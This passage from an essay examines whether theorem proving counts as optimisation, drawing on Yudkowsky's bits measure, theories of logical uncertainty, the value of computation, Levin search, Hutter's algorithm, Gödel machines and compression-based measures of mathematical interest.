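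The reply was that the measure is how surprising an outcome would be if there were no optimiser, even for someone who knows that there is one. Knowing about the optimiser makes the outcome less surprising but doesn't change this conditional surprise. Garrett objected that nobody would define an atom by how well the hypothesis "there are atoms here" predicts the world, and asked why optimisation should be defined that way. The other commenter answered that the bits measure how much optimisation there is without defining what it is, just as an object's length doesn't define "object".

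For theorems, the reply works only if the outcome is something the prover can change. A prover can change whether anyone has a proof, but not whether one exists. An observer who knows exactly which statements are provable may still have no idea whether anyone would have a proof of a particular statement by Friday if the prover were switched off. The zero-bits argument therefore depends on scoring the outcome "the theorem has a proof" rather than "someone has found a proof".

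We can't avoid this assumption by supposing that the observer also knows the prover's program and can work out that it will succeed, because that would include the prover in the default, which is meant to leave it out. Finding a proof should score zero only if the proof would certainly have been found anyway, for instance because an equally good prover was also working on the problem.

Yudkowsky makes the usefulness of talking about goals depend on what the observer knows. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he says that if a coin always lands heads, there is no need to say that it wants to, because "it always lands heads" is a complete description. Talk of goals becomes useful when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps, especially after disturbing it, but can still predict roughly where it will end up. A sufficiently powerful mind might predict human brains like the moving parts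 of a machine and never need to mention goals, but it could still calculate how unlikely a proof would be without the mathematician.

### Perfect checkers and ten million bits

The exchange about checkers under Yudkowsky's post began when a commenter called David compared a program that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak in a mountain range. If both reach equally rare heights, they get the same number of bits, although the second task seems harder. Yudkowsky answered that he was measuring the size of the target, not the effort of reaching it, because a problem that baffles one mind may be easy for another.

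Yudkowsky then used checkers, which researchers had recently solved, to show where he thought David's argument led. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Checkers Terminator* describes how Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta had a program that would at worst draw, in a game with about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. If ease of solution removed the need for optimisation, Yudkowsky wrote, it was "now clear that playing checkers requires no optimization power".

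Several readers took this as his own opinion. One objected that a deterministic solution may still have taken optimisation to produce. Another suggested that a deterministic program can count as an optimiser if its final state is easier to predict than its next move, as with a program that uses A* to solve a maze. A later comment, evidently Yudkowsky's, cleared up the misunderstanding by explaining that the checkers program is an optimiser, and the most powerful one possible for that game from the standard starting position, though perhaps not the most efficient. The comment described the program's determinism and provable correctness as "entirely irrelevant".

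This is the right answer on Yudkowsky's definition. Suppose that a player making random legal moves would avoid defeat against a certain strong opponent in one game out of a million. The program's draw then scores about 20 bits, because the score depends on the random player's chances and not on whether the program could have played differently.

How to add up the bits over many games is less clear. If the program draws a thousand games, we could credit it with 20,000 bits or say that the programmers did all the work once. Yudkowsky discusses the same choice for the chess computer Deep Blue, which was a single piece of optimisation for its programmers but had to optimise every game separately. He thinks people judging how impressive the results are count only the writing of the program, provided it seems an obvious program to write.

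The philosopher Toby Ord illustrated the point about effort with two tasks that each require outputting 10 million bits. In the first, no two consecutive bits may differ, so only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, which gives 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. In the second, the bits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so this task scores lower, though it is obviously much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can complete by printing ten million zeros.

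Yudkowsky replied that the string looks easy because the reader thinks of the short program without noticing the effort. (He called it the alternating-bits problem, which isn't what Ord described, but there are also two alternating strings, so the number is the same.) If someone could only submit random strings to a black box and learn whether each was right, the string would be harder to find than a song. He concluded that "impressiveness" is a complicated human notion, and that one should build it from the simpler notion of optimisation.

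A further comment objected that the black box changes the problem. If the box gave a graded score, the string would again be much easier than the song. The arithmetic supports this. Let the score be the number of neighbouring bits that differ. Flipping every bit from some position onwards changes only one pair of neighbours, so a program can go through the positions in order, keep each flip that lowers the score, and finish in about ten million tries. With only "right" or "wrong" as feedback, the target is the same size, but the program would need about 2⁹'⁹⁹⁹'⁹⁹⁹ tries on average.

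Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, raised the general objection that tiny targets in huge spaces are sometimes trivial to hit, while larger targets in moderate spaces can be practically impossible. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he describes intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, because efficiency takes account of resources. The concession is important for proofs because the number of bits can't by itself distinguish a hard theorem from an easy one with a long proof.

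### Three baselines for one proof

Consider a theorem and all strings of 80 symbols from an alphabet of 32. Since 32 is 2⁵, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ such strings. Suppose that 2¹⁰ of them are valid proofs of the theorem, and that a prover prints one of these. Its score depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | What is scored | Default probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings equally likely | The string is a valid proof | 2¹⁰ ÷ 2⁴⁰⁰ | 390 |
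| An observer who knows what is provable | The theorem has a proof | 1 | 0 |
| A reasoner with limited time | Someone will find a proof without this prover | ⅛ | 3 |

The figure of 390 measures how rare proofs are among strings. It doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, and *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* uses this kind of counting in deterministic settings, where there are no probabilities. But it does depend on the notation used for proofs. If the alphabet had 64 symbols and the proofs used only the original 32, there would be 2⁴⁸⁰ strings and the same prover would score 470 bits.

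A more natural count might include only the strings that obey the rules of inference. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ of these, including all the proofs of this theorem. The prover then scores 30 bits, and the other 360 bits were for writing legal steps, which even a very bad prover does. *How to measure optimisation power* asks what exactly a "random try" is, and that question therefore has no neutral answer here. A try could be a random string or a random legal derivation, and the chance of success differs between the two by a factor of 2³⁶⁰.

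A photocopier that reproduces the proof also scores 390 bits. Such a high score is overwhelming evidence against random typing, but it doesn't show what did produce the proof. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared this to a familiar fault in statistics. To infer that an optimiser was at work, one also has to know how likely an optimiser would be to produce the result. If every optimiser under consideration would score at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser.

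In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter suggests Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing, as a property that objects have independently of observers. As a baseline, it would not depend on anyone's beliefs, and it varies only by a limited amount with the programming language. It handles Ord's string well, since a very short program prints it, but it fails for proofs because it ignores running time. A program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first valid proof of a given theorem needs only the theorem, a proof checker and a loop. Such a program is hardly longer for a theorem that takes a billion years to prove than for one it proves at once. On this baseline no proof is much of an achievement, which is close to the earlier result of zero bits.

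An observer who knows what is provable gives "the theorem has a proof" probability 1 both before and after the search. The score is therefore 0 bits whether the prover succeeds or runs for a year and finds nothing. This correctly measures how much the prover changed the mathematical facts, but it is useless for comparing provers.

The remaining figure, 3 bits, measures how unlikely success seemed to one reasoner, and it can combine two kinds of ignorance. Suppose the reasoner thought there was a ½ chance that the theorem was provable and, if it was, a ¼ chance that someone would find a proof without the prover. The probability of success was then ½ × ¼ = ⅛, so 1 of the 3 bits comes from the theorem being provable and 2 come from someone finding the proof. An observer who knew the theorem was provable would count only the 2 bits for finding the proof. This is the clearest sign that the zero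 comes from scoring the wrong event.

But the number of bits depends on whose credence is used. An expert with a credence of ½ would credit the prover with 1 bit, and a beginner with a credence of 1/1,024 would credit it with 10, so poor judgement can make a prover look powerful. The number of bits also doesn't increase in step with effort. A comment on Yudkowsky's post describes a hypothetical AI whose only goal is that a certain coin shouldn't land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporises the coin, then spends vast resources checking that it is gone, and still scores about 1 bit. Similarly, a prover that spends a year proving a theorem to which the expert gave a credence of ½ scores only 1 bit.

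The 3 bits depend less on one person's beliefs if the default probability is a frequency. If people without the prover find proofs for one in eight of a large class of similar theorems, the default probability is ⅛. Someone still has to choose the class and a time limit. Another commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thinks finding the default distribution is basically the entire problem, because choosing it means deciding which tasks are hard. The default probability of getting a taco depends on whether one is in Berkeley or in a desert, and the default probability of proving a theorem depends on who else is working on it and with what methods.

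### Reasoners who haven't worked it out

The 3-bit baseline requires a theory that allows a credence of ½ in a statement that logic has already settled. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it gives every theorem probability 1. Several philosophers and statisticians tried to relax this requirement long before anyone asked about optimisation power.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking responded to a difficulty that the statistician Leonard Savage had raised for the theory of personal probability. To comply fully with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed starting from what a person knows instead of what logic implies. In his sense, a statement is possible for a person if the person doesn't know that it's false.

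Hacking also denied that people know everything that follows by modus ponens from what they know. Someone may know that the bridge is closed, and know that if the bridge is closed the bus is late, without having put the two together. They can then be certain of both premises but have a credence of 0.6 in the conclusion without being irrational. When they do put the two together, their credence should rise to 1, though they have observed nothing new. Hacking's weaker standard permits intermediate credences in theorems, but it doesn't determine whether the right one is ⅛ or ⅞.

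I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking, was more interested in how such probabilities change. He called them evolving probabilities, and later dynamic probabilities, and chess was one of his main examples. Both players can see the whole board and the rules are fixed, so every position is already won, lost or drawn with best play. Yet a player may reasonably think a position has an even chance of being won, notice a promising sacrifice, and raise that probability to 0.9 after ten minutes' thought, even though the position hasn't changed. Chess programs do something similar when they give a position a numerical value and revise it after looking further ahead.

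Good's idea, applied to the theorem, spreads the 3 bits over time. Suppose a reasoner's credence that there will be a proof rises from ⅛ to ¼ after a useful lemma, then to ½, and then to 1 when the proof is complete. Each doubling removes one bit of the original surprise. This is attractive because it gives partial credit before the proof is finished. But an email saying that a colleague is close to a proof could also double the reasoner's credence, even though reading it isn't a step in the proof. The total measures what the reasoner has learned, and only some of that is due to the prover.

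In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman made the reasoner's limits an explicit part of the theory. He assigns probabilities to a finite set of statements. Something counts as proved only if one can derive it without using statements outside the set, and the probabilities must obey the usual laws only as far as these derivations show. If the set contains "91 is prime" but no facts about multiples of 7, a credence of 0.4 in it is acceptable. If one adds the statements needed to calculate that 7 × 13 = 91 and conclude that 91 is not prime, the credence must be 0.

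This suggests reporting a score together with the resources behind its baseline, as in "3 bits, for a reasoner with these statements and no others". Two people who disagree about a score could then check whether they are assuming the same statements. They might still disagree, since the laws of probability usually allow many credences for statements that those don't settle. The logical inductor removes much of this freedom, but only in the long run, and under all of these theories the score still depends on the reasoner as well as the proof.

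### Supposing that 91 were prime

To consider what could have been otherwise, one usually has to suppose something contrary to fact. To calculate the default, one supposes that nobody had run the prover. This is as ordinary as supposing that it hadn't rained, and it conflicts with no law of logic. The theorem still has its proofs in the imagined situation, but nobody has written one down.

Other suppositions are impossible. A deterministic program's output follows from its code and its input, so "this program, given this input, prints something else" contradicts arithmetic just as "91 is prime" does. Anyone who measures the checkers program by the moves it might have made, while keeping the program fixed, supposes something impossible. In classical logic, an impossible supposition together with the truths that contradict it entails every statement, so we can't use it to work out what would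 have happened.

According to David Lewis's theory, the best-known theory of such conditionals, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible situations most like ours in which A is true. If there are no such situations, the conditional is trivially true. The theory therefore doesn't help here, because it makes both "if 91 were prime, 7 × 13 would still be 91" and "if 91 were prime, 7 × 13 would not be 91" true. Some philosophers, including Daniel Nolan, add impossible situations in which 91 is prime but not everything is true. One must then decide which of these situations is most like ours, and neither arithmetic nor the theory determines whether it is one where 7 × 13 is 93 or one where a prime may have two smaller factors.

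A limited reasoner can avoid the question by asking "what if it turns out that" instead of "what if it had been". Someone who hasn't factorised 91 can use the standard formula for conditional credence:

credence in B, given A = credence in (A and B) ÷ credence in A.

If a reasoner's credence that 91 is prime is 0.4, and their credence that it is prime and passes a certain quick test is also 0.4, then dividing the second by the first gives 1, so the reasoner is sure that 91 will pass the test if it turns out to be prime. This calculation doesn't involve an impossible situation. But once the reasoner works out that 91 is 7 × 13 and lowers both credences to zero, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no result. The reasoner can therefore use it to suppose that 91 is prime only before finding out that this is false.

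Someone who measures the optimisation in a proof after reading it already has a credence of 1 that the theorem has a proof, so to recover the baseline they have to reconstruct what they would have believed before. People do this badly, since a good proof often seems obvious in hindsight. Yudkowsky describes a similar effect, where our minds find a solution without apparent effort and an equally good one then doesn't seem improbable to us, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. Writing down a forecast before the search starts avoids the problem.

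### Imperfect search as uncertainty

Demski suggested a closer connection between searching and believing while discussing with another researcher why machine learning systems can turn out differently from what their designers wanted. In much of machine learning, designers can't compute the quantity they care about, such as a model's accuracy on data not yet collected. Demski calls this optimisation under uncertainty. In principle, one can convert it into ordinary optimisation by assigning probabilities to the unknowns and maximising the expected value, but this is rarely practical.

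The other researcher wondered whether the theory could treat search and uncertainty as one part and the goal as another. Demski agreed that search and uncertainty would merge, because imperfect search is a case of logical uncertainty. He doubted that one could always separate a learning system's search from its prior assumptions.

Searching for the cheapest round trip through six cities illustrates his point. The traveller knows the cost of every link, so no further observation could help. Not knowing which trip is cheapest is like not knowing a digit of pi, and a perfect reasoner would know either one without searching.

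The same description fits provers that estimate how much work remains. AlphaProof's value for a proof state and LeanProgress's number of remaining steps both predict facts that logic already determines, so one can score them as forecasts. If searching well depends partly on accurate beliefs, better forecasts should lead to more proofs. When George and colleagues replaced LeanProgress's predictor with a more accurate one, the prover found slightly more proofs.

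But the experiment also shows that the estimates don't determine the search. With the same predictor, the prover did well or badly depending on how heavily it weighted the predictions. Two reasoners can agree about how likely each approach is to succeed and still search differently, because one persists with the most likely approach while the other spreads its effort. Logical uncertainty accounts for at most one component of search, because it describes what the reasoners don't know without specifying what to do about it.

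Some searches also involve no credences. The British Museum algorithm writes out possible proofs in a fixed order without estimating anything. Any search order can be described as trying the string most likely to be a proof next, so for such programs "logical uncertainty" is only another name for the order of search. The term has content when a program produces estimates that an outsider can compare with the results, as AlphaProof does.

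One of Demski's own examples in the discussion doesn't fit the suggestion either. Machine learning researchers often stop training early and keep a model that scores worse on the training data than it could, because that data is only a stand-in for the data the model will be used on later. The search is imperfect by its stated objective because of uncertainty about the world, which no amount of calculation would remove. Proof search involves much less of this uncertainty, because the axioms and the goal are fixed before it starts and a proof that the checker accepts is normally all that is needed. So the suggestion fits logic better than it fits the machine learning problems that prompted it.

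A mathematician usually becomes certain that a theorem has a proof by completing one, whereas an architect who is certain that a house can stand must still build it. But a mathematician can also know that a proof exists before finding it. For the four clauses about p and q, a little algebra proves that the penalty is never zero, so a resolution refutation must exist. Someone who has done this algebra is certain that a refutation exists but still has to find its three steps.

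## Choosing the next inference

A reasoner who is certain that the four clauses about p and q have a refutation still has to choose a first step. Resolution can combine any two of the clauses, which makes six pairs. Four pairs give p, "not p", q or "not q", all of which are useful. The other two give only a triviality such as "q or not q". The rules permit all six steps and don't rank them, so if any part of deduction is optimisation, it is probably the choice of step. To optimise that choice, a reasoner has to estimate how useful a step will be before taking it.

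### What a computation is worth

In 1968 Matheson pointed out that choosing what to compute is a decision problem like any other, with benefits and drawbacks to weigh. I. J. Good independently proposed using the same idea to control the search in chess programs. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied it to the board game Othello. Their program examined positions in order of estimated usefulness. It soundly beat a program that evaluated positions in the same way but used a standard search method, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

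*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of any computation as the expected improvement in the final decision from carrying it out and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. A reasoner should keep carrying out the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then act.

Suppose a mathematician could finish a proof with either of two independent lemmas. She gives lemma A a probability of 0.5 and thinks an attempt will take 4 hours. She gives lemma B a probability of only 0.2, but an attempt will take just 1 hour. If one attempt fails, she will try the other. Her expected times are

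B first: 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 hours

A first: 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 hours.

Suppose a mathematician can finish a proof by proving either of two lemmas. Lemma A would take four hours to try and has a 0.5 chance of success, while lemma B would take one hour and has a 0.2 chance. If the chances are independent, her chance of finishing the proof is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 in either order, but she should try B first because that gives the shorter expected time. In general, she should start with the lemma that has the higher probability of success per hour, which is 0.2 for B and 0.125 for A.

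These probabilities are credences about matters that logic may already have settled, so the method needs a theory of credence in unproved statements, such as Hacking's, Good's or Gaifman's.

The choice also depends on the value of the proof, measured in hours like the time each attempt takes. If the proof is worth 6 hours of the mathematician's time, an attempt at B is worth 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 0.2 hours and an attempt at A is worth 0.5 × 6 − 4 = −1 hour, so she should try B and give up if it fails. If the proof is worth 20 hours, she should try one and then try the other if the first fails. Starting with B is worth 0.6 × 20 − 4.2 = 7.8 hours, and starting with A is worth 7.5 hours.

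### Looking one step ahead

Working out the best continuation is usually too difficult, so Russell and Wefald's program evaluated each step as if it were the last. They acknowledged that this assumption does not hold in general, and it gives the wrong answer for the lemmas. When the proof is worth 20 hours, a single attempt at A is worth 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6 hours and a single attempt at B is worth 3 hours, so a mathematician who looked only one step ahead would start with A.

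The assumption works less well when a proof needs several lemmas together. Suppose a theorem is worth 10 hours of work and follows from two lemmas, each of which is certain to take 1 hour to prove. Proving both gives a net gain of 8 hours. But proving only one takes an hour and doesn't give the theorem, so someone who looked only one step ahead would never start.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove in *Selecting Computations* that a reasoner that looks only one step ahead may stop computing too early but never too late, because whenever looking one step ahead favours more computing, the optimal policy does too. They also show that the expected number of steps under the optimal policy is at most the expected gain from perfect information divided by the cost of a step.

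In a particular case, however, deliberation may have no limit. Suppose, to adapt one of their examples, that someone must choose between two provers. One is known to solve half of all problems of a certain kind. The other is equally likely to be one that solves a third of them or one that solves two-thirds. Each success by the second prover doubles the odds that it is the better one, and each failure halves them. For a suitable cost per trial, the best policy is to keep testing it until either successes or failures lead by two. Each pair of trials has a 4 in 9 chance of producing one success and one failure, which leaves the odds unchanged. A perfectly rational person could therefore spend more on the choice than it was worth, though the chance of still being undecided after ten pairs is only about 3 in 10,000.

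Another of their results is awkward for provers that give each candidate step a score of its own, as given-clause provers do. Suppose that option X is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, that option Y is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and that the value of option Z is known. All the uncertain values are equally likely, and checking X or Y costs 0.2. The value of checking each one first depends on Z:

| Value of Z | Value of checking X first | Value of checking Y first |
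|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.1375 | 0.2 |

One should check X first when Z is worth 0 and Y first when Z is worth 1, even though X and Y themselves are unchanged. So no method that scores each option without considering the others gives the right order in both cases. The two lemmas are an easy case, because each can be scored separately by its probability of success per hour, and this always gives the right order.

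Hay and colleagues also criticise the family of formulas that includes AlphaProof's. These come from the study of slot machines, where each trial of a poor machine loses real money. Simulating a poor move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so these formulas avoid unpromising moves too much. They also don't indicate when to stop. Rules based on the value of computation did better in tests on one-shot decisions and on the game of Go. But AlphaProof found difficult proofs with its formula, so a formula doesn't have to be ideal for that purpose.

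### Deciding how to decide

Trying lemma B first saves 18 minutes on average. If the mathematician spends half an hour working this out, she loses 12 minutes overall. She could first estimate whether the calculation is worth doing, but that estimate also takes time, and so does deciding whether to make it. Leonard Savage, who raised the difficulty about betting on a remote digit of pi, asked whether allowing for the effort of thinking would "entail paradox".

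Nobody can complete an endless series of decisions, each about the one before, because every real computation takes at least some minimum time. Without that minimum, the series could end in a finite time. If each decision took a tenth as long as the one it was about, all of them together would add only a ninth to the original task. People do stop at some point, but it is hard to explain why stopping there is rational. Thorstad (2022) still treats this regress as an unsolved problem in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*.

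Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives the most thorough mathematical treatment. In one of his examples, a person can take $100 or a gamble that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person knows the rule but not what it implies, so Lipman treats "prime" and "not prime" as two possible states of the world, even though one of them is logically impossible. The person can also test the number, but may not know how long the test will take, and could buy a book of algorithms to find out. Each new set of options brings new uncertainty, which leads to further options.

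Lipman asks whether this process can end in a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of reducing one's uncertainty about the options in it. Levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on are not always enough, because a procedure could use a computation from level 0, then one that first appears at level 1, then one from level 2, and so on without end. That procedure belongs to none of the numbered levels. Lipman therefore adds a level after all of them, then more levels after that, and proves that a long enough sequence eventually stops growing. The proof assumes a limit on how much a single computation can reveal. Without that limit, there would always be more possible computations than the person's states of uncertainty could describe.

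According to Lipman, we can assume that people at the fixed point choose whatever option seems best to them, because every way of improving their judgement is already among the options. Only the theorist works through the levels, to describe the person's situation completely.

This shows that a limited reasoner can consistently be described as optimising, but the description rules out very little. The proof doesn't show how to construct the fixed point, and it takes people's perceptions as given, with almost no restrictions on them, so someone who spends a week on a hopeless lemma because it seemed best counts as choosing optimally. Lipman also points out that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. The person has to see which option seems best without further calculation, since any further calculation would itself be one of the options.

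### Carroll's tortoise

Rules of inference also lead to a regress. In a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It doesn't yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise agrees but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs another premise, that if all three are true, the conclusion must be true, and so on forever.

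The usual lesson is that a rule of inference isn't another premise, so someone who reasons by modus ponens must at some point apply it instead of just agreeing that it is correct. Similarly, someone deciding how to decide must at some point act on a choice instead of assessing it. Both regresses start when a reasoner treats the method for taking a step as one more thing to consider.

In Carroll's regress, the new premises don't bring the tortoise any closer to the conclusion, and even infinitely many wouldn't help, because it would still have only premises. In the decision regress, thinking about how to decide is often worthwhile, as when ten minutes with a book of algorithms saves a week of work. A mathematician can also stop deliberating at any level and try a lemma, perhaps a badly chosen one, whereas a tortoise that stops without applying a rule has no conclusion. Finally, the decision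 regress arises only for reasoners who are unsure what their information implies, while Carroll's arises even for a reasoner with unlimited time.

In both cases, the reasoner must eventually use some procedure without first assessing it. A program must carry out its next instruction, even if that instruction is to estimate the value of a computation. But that procedure may have been optimised beforehand. For example, although AlphaProof doesn't evaluate whether to consult its neural network, training adjusted that network over the equivalent of 80,000 days of computing. Evolution and education may have optimised human reasoning in a similar way. So the regress proves that a reasoner can't optimise all of its reasoning while using it, but any part of that reasoning could have been optimised earlier.

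### Trying every program

Some theoretical methods run every possible procedure at once, which seems to avoid the need to choose a good one. Leonid Levin published the first, now called Levin search, in 1973. It applies to problems where a program can quickly check a proposed solution, such as finding a proof of a given theorem. Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of length l bits a 2⁻ˡ share of the computing time. It checks everything the programs produce and stops at the first correct answer. If some program of length l would take t steps to produce a correct answer and have it checked, Levin search takes at most 2ˡ × t steps.

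A simpler version lists the programs and gives every second step to program 1, every second remaining step to program 2, and so on. The order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. If program 20 would find and check a proof in 1,000 steps, this method finds one within about a billion steps.

The factor 2ˡ doesn't depend on the theorem, so computer scientists call it a constant, and in theory Levin search is as fast as the best possible prover apart from this constant. But for a program of only 100 bits, the constant is about 10³⁰, which turns one second into 4 × 10²² years. For a program containing AlphaProof's network of 3 billion parameters, even at one bit per parameter, the constant would have about 900 million digits. Levin search sets each program's priority in advance by its length, without estimating how likely the program is to succeed.

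Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, almost removes the multiplying factor. His method starts with any correct but possibly slow program for a problem and looks for faster ones. It has three parts that run side by side:

- The first, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program always gives the same answers as the original and never takes longer than a stated bound. It adds each such program to a list.
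- The second, also with 10%, calculates these time bounds for the problem at hand.
- The third, with the remaining 80%, runs the program with the lowest bound found so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, changing to a faster program when one turns up.

If p is any program that has such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

5 · t(x) + d · s(x) + c,

where t(x) is the proved bound on p's running time and s(x) is the time it takes to calculate that bound. The constants d and c depend on p but not on x. Hutter uses matrix multiplication as an example. The standard method for two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and a known alternative takes some multiple of n²·⁸¹. Nobody knows whether a method exists that takes only about n² log n steps. If one does, and if it has a suitable proof, Hutter's algorithm will eventually be at most about five times slower, although nobody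 has told it what the method is.

The part that looks for proofs is the British Museum algorithm again, a plain enumeration of every proof. Its cost is in the constant c, which Hutter calculates to be about 40 × 2^(L+1) times a multiple of L², where L is the length in bits of the proof about p. If L is 1,000, which is about 125 characters of text, and the multiple is 1, then c is about 10³⁰⁹ steps. Each additional character makes it about 256 times larger. In the matrix example, even for matrices with 10¹⁰⁰ rows, the algorithm would finish the multiplication by the standard method, within about 10³⁰¹ steps, long before it reached such a proof. (A modified version can remember the proofs it has found, so it pays this cost only once.)

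Hutter suggests replacing the plain enumeration with a better theorem prover, which could make the constants smaller. But that prover would still need a way to choose its steps. His algorithm also relies on a formal system that can't be justified from within. If the system is consistent, it can't prove that the algorithm always works, because such a proof would also prove the system's consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

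### A machine that rewrites its own search

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) tries to optimise the proof search too. A Gödel machine begins with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and the quantity it should maximise. In one of his applications, the machine must prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture for a reward of 1/t, where t is the time taken. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now will achieve more than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.

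That comparison is meant to deal with the regress. The option of continuing to search includes every better change the machine might find later, and the benefits of a change include its effects on all later changes. Schmidhuber therefore describes all the levels of deciding how to decide as "collapsed into one".

The searcher runs programs that write proofs, whereas Hutter's lists proofs by length. It divides time among the programs much as Levin search does. In phase i, a program with initial probability P gets 2ⁱ × P steps, if that is at least one. A program with probability 1/8 starts in phase 3 with 1 step, then gets 2 steps in phase 4 and 4 in phase 5. This improves on Hutter's method when a proof is long but repetitive, because a short program can write it. But the searcher still works through a fixed list, in an order that depends on probabilities somebody chose beforehand.

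Schmidhuber says that the constants in Levin's and Hutter's methods are typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and that a Gödel machine could in principle find and use a proof that reduces them. But it has to find that proof with its original searcher, which has a similar constant. In one of his examples, a Gödel machine controls an agent whose fridge is empty at eight in the evening, and the shops close at half past eight. The machine only has to prove that leaving now is better than staying, not work out the best route to the shop. That proof may well be short, but the optimality theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will find it before the shops close.

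The theorem also applies only to changes whose benefits the machine can prove from its axioms. Schmidhuber ends by asking which useful theorems to add to the axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch. Until its first successful rewrite, a Gödel machine depends on an unexamined procedure as much as any other program does.

### Which theorem to pursue

So far, the value of a proof has been a given number, such as 20 hours. Somebody has to choose that number, and the choice determines which theorems are worth attempting. A theory that described all of mathematics as optimisation would also need an objective function for making that choice.

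One possible criterion for choosing the next inference is compression, which means describing the same thing with fewer symbols. *Unifying Computing and Cognition* (Wolff, 2008) describes logic, mathematics and much of human thought as ways of removing repetition from information while keeping its power to describe. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) argues more specifically that compression distinguishes the mathematics people value from the much larger set of everything one could formally deduce.

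Aksenov and colleagues' basic example is the way we write numbers. With a single symbol for one, writing 999,999 takes 999,999 symbols. Adding five symbols, for ten, a hundred and so on up to 100,000, reduces this to 54, nine of each. The same five symbols greatly shorten every large number below a million. This works because the order of the ones doesn't matter. They prove that when order matters and any string is allowed, some strings shrink only by a constant factor, even with many more abbreviations.

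They then measured Lean's main library, which contains hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems. Each entry refers to others, which refer to others, down to primitive symbols. An entry's written length stays about the same however many layers lie beneath it, but its length with every reference fully expanded roughly doubles with each layer. The longest entry expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Human mathematics behaves like the numbers in this respect, rather than like the arbitrary strings.

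This is good evidence that people organise mathematics in a compressible way, but weaker evidence that compression is their aim. Any library will show the same doubling if its entries are short and each refers to about two entries in the layer below, whether or not the theorems are worth knowing. The library also contains only what people chose to include, so measuring it can't show how compressible the mathematics they left out would have been.

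Aksenov and colleagues propose using compression to measure how interesting a theorem is, in order to guide automated provers. A theorem scores highly on one of their measures if it has a short statement and an enormous proof. But so does a statement of the trillionth digit of pi, which takes one line to write and a very long calculation to prove. They suggest a refinement based on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives a theorem credit for supporting other valuable theorems. The digit of pi would then score badly because nothing else depends on it. However, nothing depends on a newly proved theorem either, so provers would need to predict which new theorems will become important.

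They acknowledge that a statement can be interesting without being compressible. If Goldbach's conjecture were true but had no proof, they wouldn't count it as part of human mathematics, although they agree that people find it interesting.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) raises a more general difficulty. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "understanding is compression", and Kepler's laws both compress and explain the records of the planets' positions. Shorthand would also compress those records, but it wouldn't explain anything about the planets. So a measure of length alone leaves out whatever makes Kepler's kind of compression valuable.

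Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) proposes a different quantity, the improvement in an observer's ability to compress what they know. On this account, something already familiar is no longer interesting, however compact it is. Place notation is a great discovery for someone who has only counted in ones, but a person who grew up with it learns nothing from seeing it again. This explains why mathematicians lose interest in solved problems, but it also means the value of a theorem changes as its audience learns.

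Usefulness is no easier to calculate in advance. In 1940 G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for the theory of numbers, which now underlies widely used codes. Usefulness is easier to judge for a definite goal. AlphaProof, for example, practises on variants of a hard problem only because they may help it solve the original. Its success rate on past Olympiad problems rose with this extra training, but it also used about a hundred times as much computing, so the figures don't isolate the benefit of choosing useful theorems. OpenAI's October results are even less informative about choosing theorems, because they came from an evaluation on a set of problems.

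Another objection, reconstructed here, is that mathematicians change their aims while they work. For about two thousand years, people tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians developed geometries in which the postulate is false, and came to value them for their own sake. If the objective had been to prove the postulate, studying those geometries would have been useful only for showing that no proof existed.

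Someone who thinks mathematics is optimisation could answer that both projects served a more general aim, such as understanding space or compressing what is known about it. This answer is informative only if we can state the aim in advance. If we adjust it after each change of direction, any history would count as maximising it. A Gödel machine can also change its objective, but only after proving that the change is an improvement by the old objective. The mathematicians who took up the new geometries had no such proof, and many of their successors came to think that the old question had been the wrong one.

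## What the answer means for theories of intelligence

An aim chosen after the fact can fit a single reasoner as easily as it fits the history of mathematics. Anyone who defends a theory of intelligence as optimisation has to rule out such aims before claiming that the theory covers deduction.

### A utility function for any behaviour

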